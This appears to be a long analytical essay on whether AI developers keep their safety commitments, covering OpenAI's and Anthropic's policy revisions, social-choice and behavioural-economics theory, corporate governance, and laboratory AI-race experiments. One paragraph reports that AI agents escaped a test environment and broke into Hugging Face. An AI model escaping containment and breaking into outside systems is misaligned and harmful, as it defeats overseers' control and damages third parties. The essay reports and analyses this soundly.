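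OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. The company first revised it in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). One addition, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

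The full clause is narrower than the announcement's opening sentence suggests. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's system exists and lacks the safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. This last condition prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

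### When the promises fell due

Both companies have also kept burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It narrowed the rule on insiders in the same month. A present-biased developer might well relax a requirement just as it became burdensome, but that is also when engineers find out which parts of it are useful.

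OpenAI faced a harder case in 2026. In July some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

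Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the highest level. The delay was short, but OpenAI accepted an immediate setback for a later benefit, which the developer in the example refuses to do. The break-in may have made the benefit seem much larger, and even a present-biased developer will act if the benefit is large enough.

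### New information and conditional promises

A broken promise, like Amodei's change of mind about slowing down, may be a consistent response to new information. Suppose a developer loses 10 by slowing down first, but gains 15 if rivals follow and 5 if they don't. If it thinks rivals are 80 per cent likely to follow, it expects to gain 13 and promises to slow down. If it later puts the chance at 20 per cent, it expects to gain only 7 and withdraws the promise.

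Anthropic describes its change of policy in much this way. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its evidence was too ambiguous and the politics were unfavourable. Some of this was new information, since nobody knew in 2023 how hard it would be to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon. But Anthropic already knew about the competition, because its first policy warned of a "race to the bottom".

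Consistent actors also should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If a developer expects to think next year that its rules are too strict, it should think so now. A long series of revisions that all loosened the rules would therefore suggest inconsistency. The actual record is less clear, because the revisions went both ways and the first policy deliberately included wide safety margins that better tests might make unnecessary.

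Another possibility is that the promises always depended on what rivals did. A developer that promises to pause if others pause, and then continues because they don't, has not reversed anything. OpenAI's framework has included an explicit condition of this kind since April 2025. OpenAI must announce any use of it, so outsiders can check whether a rival's release came first.

The argument works less well for Anthropic's original promise. That promise made an exception for rivals only in an extreme emergency, and ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable part. Anthropic's 2026 policy also describes the earlier one as applying regardless of what other developers did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling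 Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts the change as abandoning a commitment. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, did not work there when the company made the old one, so the reversal may partly reflect a change in who was deciding.

### When the best plan stops being best

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a planner with consistent preferences can want to abandon the best plan. One of their examples is a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and because they expect this, they build. The government's aims stay the same, but its plan works by influencing what other people do, and once they have acted, the government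 has no reason to carry out the plan.

A promise to pause can have the same weakness. Suppose a developer that promises to pause next year gains 6 now, because safety-minded researchers join it and rivals adopt similar policies. Pausing will cost 10 and bring a benefit of 7, a net loss of 3. Without any discounting, the possible results are:

| | Developer pauses next year | Developer carries on |
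|---|---|---|
| Others believe the promise | 3 | 6 |
| Others do not believe it | −3 | 0 |

Making the promise and keeping it is worth 3, which is better than making no promise. But by next year the developer already has the 6, and carrying on is worth 3 more than slowing down. If others foresee this, they won't believe the promise and the developer gets nothing. The developer would therefore gain by binding itself, even though it has no present bias.

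Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" in this way, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By 2026 it had received that benefit, and would lose it by changing its own policy only to the extent that rivals copied the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, raises this worry but concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. Breaking one promise also makes a developer's next one less believable, which gives a consistent developer some reason to keep its word.

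The timing of version 3.0 fits this explanation better than it fits present bias. A present-biased developer still wants its future self to slow down, and changes its mind only when the burden of doing so is immediate. Anthropic dropped its promise before reaching the levels at which it would have had to meet the strictest standards. However, the burden of keeping the promise was no longer distant. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, and a company has to start paying for stronger security long before needing it.

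### Who the rules should bind

Economists usually test for present bias by looking for people who give something up to restrict their own choices. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and paid no extra interest. A saver with consistent preferences has no use for such an account, but 28 per cent of the customers opened one.

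Whether an AI developer's preferences are consistent over time can affect whom it wants a rule to bind. Suppose that, in a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 1 if both race, 3 if both pause, and 0 if it pauses alone. A developer with consistent preferences would give up as much as 2 of its payoff for a rule that made both pause. It would give up nothing for a rule that bound only itself, since that would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. A developer that knows it is present-biased may want to bind itself even if no rival changes course.

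Kydland and Prescott's result complicates this test, because a consistent developer may also want to bind itself in order to be believed. A developer may also want to bind itself in the hope that its restraint will lead rivals to slow down, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In both cases others must see the commitment, whereas a present-biased developer would benefit just as much from a binding commitment that nobody else knew about. A secret commitment would therefore be much stronger evidence of present bias than a public one.

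Developers' public requests are mostly for rules that bind everyone, which fits the game theorists' models of developers with consistent preferences. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented his five principles as a minimum.

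But these requests do not rule out present bias. A rule that binds everyone also binds the developer that asks for it, so a developer worried about its own willpower would also support it. A developer unaware of its present bias sees no need to bind itself, so it looks consistent under the test. A developer aware of its bias may still refuse to be bound alone if it would lose more to its rivals than the commitment is worth. The requests also do not prove that developers want restraint, since a large company may favour rules that it already follows and that smaller rivals would find expensive.

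The proposed starting date would be more informative. A consistent developer that would gain from a common slowdown wants it to start as soon as practical. The present-biased developer in the example would vote against a slowdown starting this year but for the same one starting next year. A developer that supported strict rules only if they started later would look present-biased, unless it needed the time to prepare.

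Anthropic shows some signs of wanting to bind itself. It says it hoped the original policy would act as an "internal forcing function", making safeguards a condition of launching new models. It now publishes safety goals for a similar reason, because such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and is otherwise hard to prioritise. A person aware of their own present bias would talk in much the same way, but the explanation also fits a company whose departments want different things. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, on finding ways round its own safeguards, almost three months before the deadline.

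The recent pauses are different because the developers can end them whenever they like. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had suspended the general release of new advanced models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic would review its six-week delay in January and extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. A developer that distrusted its own future judgement would want someone else to decide when to resume, or would agree in advance to a penalty for resuming too soon.

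## How large organisations depart from a single consistent preference

Models of the AI race usually treat each developer as a person with one set of preferences. A real developer consists of researchers, product teams, executives, directors and investors who want different things, so it can make inconsistent decisions even if each of them is consistent. When a developer goes back on a promise, its preferences may have reversed, or different people inside it may have prevailed.

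### Majority cycles

Suppose a developer must choose between pausing, matching its rival's pace and trying to take the lead. Three equally powerful groups rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Pause | Match | Lead |
| Product staff | Match | Lead | Pause |
| Investors | Lead | Pause | Match |

The product staff want to keep releasing models, preferably without a sprint. The investors most want a lead, but they would rather save their money than spend it and only tie.

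The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each group's own ranking is transitive. The safety staff and investors prefer pausing to matching, the safety and product staff prefer matching to leading, and the product staff and investors prefer leading to pausing. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The result depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between leading and matching, matching wins and then loses to pausing. If the first vote is between pausing and matching, pausing wins and then loses to leading. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three options by saving it for the last vote. The company might announce a pause in spring and a push to lead in autumn, although nobody in it had changed their mind.

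In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have similar problems. With three or more options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- it produces a complete and transitive group ranking, whatever the members' rankings are;
- it ranks one option above another if every member does;
- its ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two;
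- no single member's preferences always prevail.

The theorem does not imply that cycles are common. If the investors preferred matching to pausing, matching would beat both of the other options. Majority voting also avoids cycles if everyone places the options on the same scale, from cautious to bold, and prefers those closer to their own favourite. The favourite of the person in the middle then wins. A decision about pace alone fits this scale fairly well, so cycles are more likely when a company is also deciding how to spend money or who should be in charge.

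### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

A board must also agree on facts. Suppose a company's policy is to stop training a model if, and only if, the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. Its three directors vote as follows:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
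| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director applies the policy correctly, yet the board accepts both reasons for stopping and still votes against stopping. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. With more than two reasons, a group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. In one of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks they can afford it. But nobody believes all three, so everyone votes against buying it.

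The board can vote on the reasons and let the policy determine the conclusion, in which case it stops, or it can vote directly on the conclusion and carry on. Developers' written safety policies take the first approach, because they specify what must follow from a test result. If executives decide each case by asking who wants to stop, the developer will sometimes break its own policy even though everyone has applied it sincerely. The contradiction is easy to miss if the three votes are months apart.

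List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives each member equal weight and treats every question alike. Organisations therefore give up one of these requirements. Companies often let their directors or a single executive settle contradictions. A group can also require a larger majority. For three questions, more than two-thirds is enough to prevent contradictions. On a board of three this means unanimity, and the directors in the table do not all agree on any question. Their company would have no official view on whether to stop, and would probably carry on by default.

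### Directors with different patience

A company could avoid voting cycles by adding up what each option is worth to its members and choosing the highest total. But Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) shows that this method makes the company's choices inconsistent over time if its members discount the future at different rates.

Suppose a company can release a model now for a benefit of 10, or finish the safety work first and gain 15 a year later. One director multiplies payoffs by 0.5 for each year of delay and the other by 0.8. Their combined valuations are:

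| | Release at once | Finish safety work first |
|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5 |
| Next year's model, judged now | 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13 | 15 × 0.5² + 15 × 0.8² = 13.35 |

The two directors release this year's model immediately and plan to finish the safety work before releasing next year's. When next year comes, the total is again 20 for releasing immediately and 19.5 for waiting, so they abandon the plan. The impatient director wanted to release both models immediately, and the patient one wanted to wait both times. But the impatient director cares so little about distant results that the patient one has more influence over plans than over immediate decisions. The company therefore behaves like a present-biased person, although neither director is present-biased.

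Jackson and Yariv prove that a company that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities is always present-biased in this way if the members value each year's results alike but discount them at different rates. More generally, they prove that a group whose members share the same results over more than two periods cannot be consistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and takes more than one member's discount rate into account.

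The inconsistency can be very small, however. In the example, the plan for next year fails only if the benefit of waiting is between 14.6 and 15.4. If the directors' yearly factors were 0.9 and 0.97, that range would shrink to between 10.68 and 10.70. The effect matters mostly in a company whose members have very different time horizons, such as investors who plan to sell soon after a stock-market listing and founders who think in decades.

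Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be consistent without a dictator if its members' influence changes over time. In the example, the directors would keep to their plan if the impatient one's share of influence fell from 50 per cent to 38 per cent after a year, and to 9 per cent after five, because they would then still weigh their options as they did when they made the plan. A company could achieve this with a binding agreement, but a board that reopens the question every year with equal votes does not.

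Jackson and Yariv also tested the idea on 60 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, who chose payoffs for groups of three other people. In one choice, the group members would receive 105, 105 and 80 from an early option, or 32, 144 and 80 from a later one. The experimenters then reduced the payoffs as if both options were a period further away, to 21, 95 and 80 or 6, 130 and 80. The early option has the higher total in the first case and the later option in the second, and more than a third of the participants switched from the early option to the later one. Over several such choices, 75 per cent were present-biased and only one person was consistent. But each participant decided alone, so the experiment shows how people balance others' interests and offers little evidence of how a board would bargain. Nobody waited for money either, and the group members'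 discount factors were very different, at 0.2 and 0.9 in this example.

### Targets instead of maximisation

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described companies as coalitions that never fully settle their disagreements. Each department has its own goals, and managers attend to whichever goal is in trouble. They set a target, or aspiration level, instead of trying to maximise anything, and look for a new plan when results fall short. Herbert Simon had called this satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough.

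In Cyert and March's formula, the next target is a weighted average of the old target, the company's own results and the results of comparable companies. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A developer aimed for a score of 100 and reached 90, while its rivals reached 120. Its next target is

0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 120 = 104.

The developer raises its target even though it missed the last one, because its rivals did better. If they had reached only 80, its target would have fallen to 92. A satisficing developer can therefore speed up or slow down with its rivals without calculating the value of a lead or the risk of catastrophe.

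OpenAI's treatment of one safety team looks like a case of shifting attention between goals. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But a company with consistent preferences could have acted the same way. It might always have cared more about products and made the promise to attract researchers, or it might have broken the promise because chips became scarcer. Leike and Fortune's sources also give one side of an internal dispute.

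Managers' attitudes to risk depend on targets as well. In 1987 March and Zur Shapira reviewed interviews and surveys in which executives described how they made risky decisions. The executives thought risks were more justified when they were missing a target than when they were meeting it, unless failure could threaten the company's survival. Many judged a risk by how bad the worst plausible result would be and paid little attention to its probability.

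These two tendencies conflict for an AI developer that has fallen behind its rivals. It has a reason to gamble, but a catastrophe would destroy the company along with everything else. Its choice may depend on which danger its managers have in mind. If they think mainly about losing customers, they may take a risk they would refuse if they were thinking about extinction.

Prospect theory also predicts that a developer will take more risks when it falls below a reference point, and a prize for the winner could lead a developer with consistent preferences to do the same. It would be better evidence of satisficing if a developer took more risks after missing an internal target that had no effect on pay, revenue or its chance of winning.

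### Standing by a failing project

Organisations may also continue a project because the people in charge do not want to admit that starting it was a mistake. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this with 240 business students who played executives of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8 per cent of the money, compared with 46 per cent from those whose chosen division had done well. The tendency to give more to a failing division was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

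Later experiments gave less clear results. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, adapted the task to advertising and product design. Across seven comparisons, participants reinvested an average of 54 per cent after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's original scenario to 365 people, who simply put more money into the more promising division. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people's reaction to bad news depends on whether they chose the investment themselves and whether the news means a financial loss. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but not reliably enough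 to assume that any large organisation will do it.

Continuing a failing project may also be sensible. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek point out that Staw's participants had too little information for either choice to be a clear mistake, and that a decision can be bad for a company but protect the manager who makes it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, found in experiments with 3,888 people that those who escalate their commitment are trusted more. A manager with consistent preferences might therefore keep a failing project going to be seen as reliable.

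Large investments in AI pose the same problem of interpretation. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and will earn $8 billion. A consistent developer that knew this would not start it. But if the developer learns this after spending $7 billion, it should finish, because another $3 billion will bring in $8 billion. A developer escalates in Staw's sense only if it continues when the remaining costs and risks outweigh the remaining benefits.

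### States as collections of organisations

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. His rational-actor model treats each government as one person pursuing an aim. His organisational model treats a government as a set of agencies that follow routines. In his model of governmental politics, decisions result from bargaining between officials with different interests and duties.

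The organisational model explains why the Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but did little to hide the launch sites. Soviet crews built the sites in the pattern they used at home, so American analysts recognised them from the air. A single actor that wanted secrecy would have camouflaged them. The rational-actor model explains the American decision to blockade Cuba nearly as well as the bargaining model does, because a president who wanted the missiles removed without a war could have chosen a blockade on his own. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose their advisers and decide whose advice counts, so a debate among officials does not show that they control the result.

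Routines could make an agreement to pause AI development fragile. Suppose a government sincerely agrees to stop, and five of its agencies and contractors each independently have a 95 per cent chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is only 77 per cent. A rival that detects a breach may conclude that the government never meant to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where cooperation depends on each side's belief that the other is rational, poor internal control could restart a race that neither government wanted.

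### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Four of the six directors made the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days Altman agreed to return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

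Evidence disclosed since then complicates the common view that this was a fight between caution and speed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit Musk had brought, that he had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

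That testimony is the best evidence in this case against treating OpenAI as a single actor. Three other directors had left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six and made four votes a majority. The company could then reverse its position on its chief executive without any of the four directors in that majority changing their minds.

The outcome is easier to reconcile with a single actor. Someone who modelled OpenAI as a company that wanted to grow under Altman would have failed to predict his dismissal but would have correctly predicted where the company stood a week later. Sutskever's reversal may also have been consistent. He may have preferred removing Altman to keeping him, but preferred keeping him to the collapse of the company, and misjudged how the employees would react. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not stop employees from leaving,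 and they had their own reasons to want him back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, divides control between two bodies. According to Fortune's report on the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that separate company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

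Public shareholders therefore have almost no formal control, and the investors in the majority-cycle example would have no vote. This arrangement resembles List and Pettit's solution of giving authority to a few people, but it does not guarantee consistency, because seven founders can have a voting cycle and the trust's directors may disagree with them. The structure suggests that its designers expected shareholders' interests to conflict with the company's other aims.

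A founder with entirely consistent preferences would have good reason to choose the same arrangement, whether to slow down over shareholders' objections or to race without their interference. Founders of other technology companies have kept control through special shares without promising to be careful. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing their votes. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive, but a higher share price still means more to give away. Investors without votes also keep some influence, because Anthropic has to keep raising money to pay for computing power and investors who dislike a pause can refuse to fund it. The first disagreement between the trust and the founders about a costly delay will reveal more about Anthropic's preferences.

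### Reasons to expect consistency

Small groups often decide more consistently than individuals do. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed experiments and concluded that groups are more likely to choose as standard game theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, for example, one side proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three offered less than individuals and were willing to accept less.

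The self-interest of groups could make an AI race more or less dangerous. Groups usually cooperate less than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma. But in games with a good and a bad equilibrium, Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) found that groups of three reached the good one more often than individuals. If AI developers behave like these groups, they would be more likely than individuals to race when the risk is low enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and more likely to pause together when a higher risk makes it a stag hunt.

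These experiments mostly test whether several people reason better than one. The members of each group share the same payoff and can discuss the problem until they agree. A safety team and a sales department have different goals and information, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts between them.

A powerful founder can settle such conflicts. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. If one person decides everything, the company has no voting cycles, and its preferences are as consistent as that person's. But a founder may be overconfident or present-biased, and he or she depends on what departments choose to report. Employees can also refuse to follow their leaders, as when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

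Competition may also eliminate inconsistent companies. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select companies that happen to behave profitably, even if nobody in them is maximising anything. Suppose the developer with the majority cycle will pay $1 billion for each switch to an option it prefers. It would spend $3 billion moving from matching to pausing, then to leading, then back to matching, where it started, while a consistent rival would keep that money.

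This selection is slow when investors are willing to fund losses for years, and it favours profitable companies even when their profits come from dangerous choices. A developer that takes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe will look successful nine times out of ten, and if the catastrophe happens, no careful competitor survives to replace it. A company can also become more consistent by ignoring one of its groups. For example, taking away the safety staff's vote ends the majority cycle but also removes the main support for pausing.

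## Experiments with people and language models in race games

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer behaves consistently, because they do not know its payoffs. In a laboratory race, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can work out what a player who wanted only money would do. A player who does something else is making mistakes, has inconsistent preferences, or wants something besides money.

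### Paying too much to win

In the simplest contest experiment, players buy chances to win a prize, and nobody gets their payment back. A player who makes a third of all the payments has a one in three chance of winning. If n players compete for a prize of v, the Nash equilibrium is for each to pay

x = v(n − 1)/n².

In equilibrium, each of four players competing for a prize of 120 pays 22.5. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 contest experiments. In 28 of them, players paid significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 per cent. In some, the average player lost money.

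One explanation is a joy of winning: people value victory itself. If this pleasure is worth w, each player pays (v + w)(n − 1)/n², so w would have to be 72 per cent of the prize to account for the median excess. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, people competed 30 times for a prize of 120 and were then asked what they would pay to win a prize of zero. More than 40 per cent paid something, and they tended to be the people who had paid more for the real prize. A developer with this preference still satisfies the axioms of expected utility, but has a higher enmity because it loses the pleasure as well as the money if it comes second.

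But confused players could produce the same results. Some may have paid for the worthless prize only because the experimenter asked them to name a sum. In another experiment with a prize of 120, Sheremeta gave some players 60 to spend and others 40. Players who chose at random would pay 30 and 20 on average. The actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0, whereas a joy of winning would have pushed both groups above the equilibrium amount of 22.5. Having more money may also make people more willing to spend it, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of mistakes. But mistakes cost players little in this game. A player who pays twice the equilibrium amount while the others keep to it still expects a profit of 3, instead of 7.5.

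Sheremeta (2016) later tested the competing explanations in an eight-part experiment. He found support for several, but impulsive behaviour mattered most. His earlier review reports that players spend less when they have earned the money. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to pay almost nothing. This is encouraging for negotiations between developers, although only two sides had to agree.

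### Leaders and followers

In experiments on patent races, players invest over several rounds while watching a rival's progress. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory in which the leader invests more than the follower and the race turns into a monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, the race did not turn into a monopoly, and leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind.

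Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found behaviour closer to their theory. Players chose between no effort, low effort and high effort, and they tried hardest when level with their rival and least when behind. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could cooperate. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finishing line. If developers behave similarly, an early agreement to pace development could collapse once superintelligence seems close.

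A follower may take more risk even if it invests less. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied a two-person tournament in which players chose between a safe and a risky strategy. The best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed together. If they do, a leader can protect its lead by copying the follower's gamble. Participants mostly chose as the theory predicted.

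Professionals may react to their rank even when it does not affect their pay. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. A prize for the best performers led people in both groups to take more risk when they were behind, but a ranking without a prize affected only the professionals. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment with 330 professionals that those who were behind took more risk even if nobody else would learn their rank. Experiments on students could therefore understate how strongly the people who run AI companies dislike being second.

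Professional biathlon offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Biathletes ski and then shoot, and those who ski hard just before shooting miss more targets. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, found that athletes skied faster before the last shooting stage when more rivals were nearby or the nearest rivals were closer. Differences in the athletes' attitudes to risk did not explain this. The result supports Armstrong's prediction that races are most dangerous when they are close, although biathletes who miss harm only themselves.

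### A laboratory AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed an experiment specifically about AI, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players represent companies. In each round both choose between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. They also earn a small payoff each round:

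| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100, and players who are level get 50 each. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player played Unsafe. A loser faces no setback and keeps the round payoffs.

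Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338. Before collecting data, the researchers publicly recorded their predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict their behaviour. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour.

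The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for players' characteristics. The makeup of the groups also differed, as 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

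Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. Such a search is more likely to turn up coincidences than a test planned in advance. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. A rival's Unsafe move in the previous round would raise a player's chance of playing Unsafe from 50 to 65 per cent, for example (a coefficient of 0.607). This resembles developers' claims that they would show restraint if their rivals did.

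The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker. Being a step further ahead lowered a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to 43 per cent (a coefficient of −0.296). The p-value of 0.048 is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out players' first moves. The coefficient also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression's other terms imply a different effect after each kind of round:

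| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, but players who had just played Unsafe were more likely to play it again if they were ahead. When the regression pools these cases, the lead has no clear effect. One reason may be that Unsafe moves create leads, so players who favor them tend to be ahead.

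The copying may also be partly an illusion. If some pairs are more reckless than others, a player's choices will resemble the rival's earlier ones even if neither reacts to the other. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that lets each pair have its own general tendency. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282. Neither that coefficient (p = 0.057) nor the one for the lead (p = 0.064) is quite significant.

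### What a player who wanted only money would do

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also stays Safe ties and gets 50 + 9, or 59. A player who plays Unsafe once wins outright with total earnings of 110.4, and has a 10 per cent chance of losing them:

0.9 × (100 + 8 × 1 + 2.4) = 99.4.

One should therefore expect people who want the most money to play Unsafe in some rounds, even at the highest risk. The same holds if the rival is less careful. The table gives a player's expected earnings, at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, from playing Unsafe in one round fewer than the rival, the same number of rounds, or one round more. The player's choices otherwise match the rival's.

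| Rival's Unsafe rounds out of nine | One fewer | The same | One more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59 | 99 |
| 3 | 11 | 43 | 68 |
| 5 | 13 | 32 | 46 |
| 7 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | 17 | 7 | – |

A player who expects the rival to play Unsafe five times should play it six times. Playing Unsafe once more than the rival remains the best choice until the rival reaches eight, when it becomes better to lose on purpose and avoid the setback. This is a simplification, because real players chose round by round without knowing when the race would end. But the average of about five Unsafe rounds in nine is not evidence of inconsistent preferences. Two players who both choose Unsafe five times expect 32 each, and would have had 59 each if both had stayed Safe, so the game is a dilemma even for people with consistent preferences.

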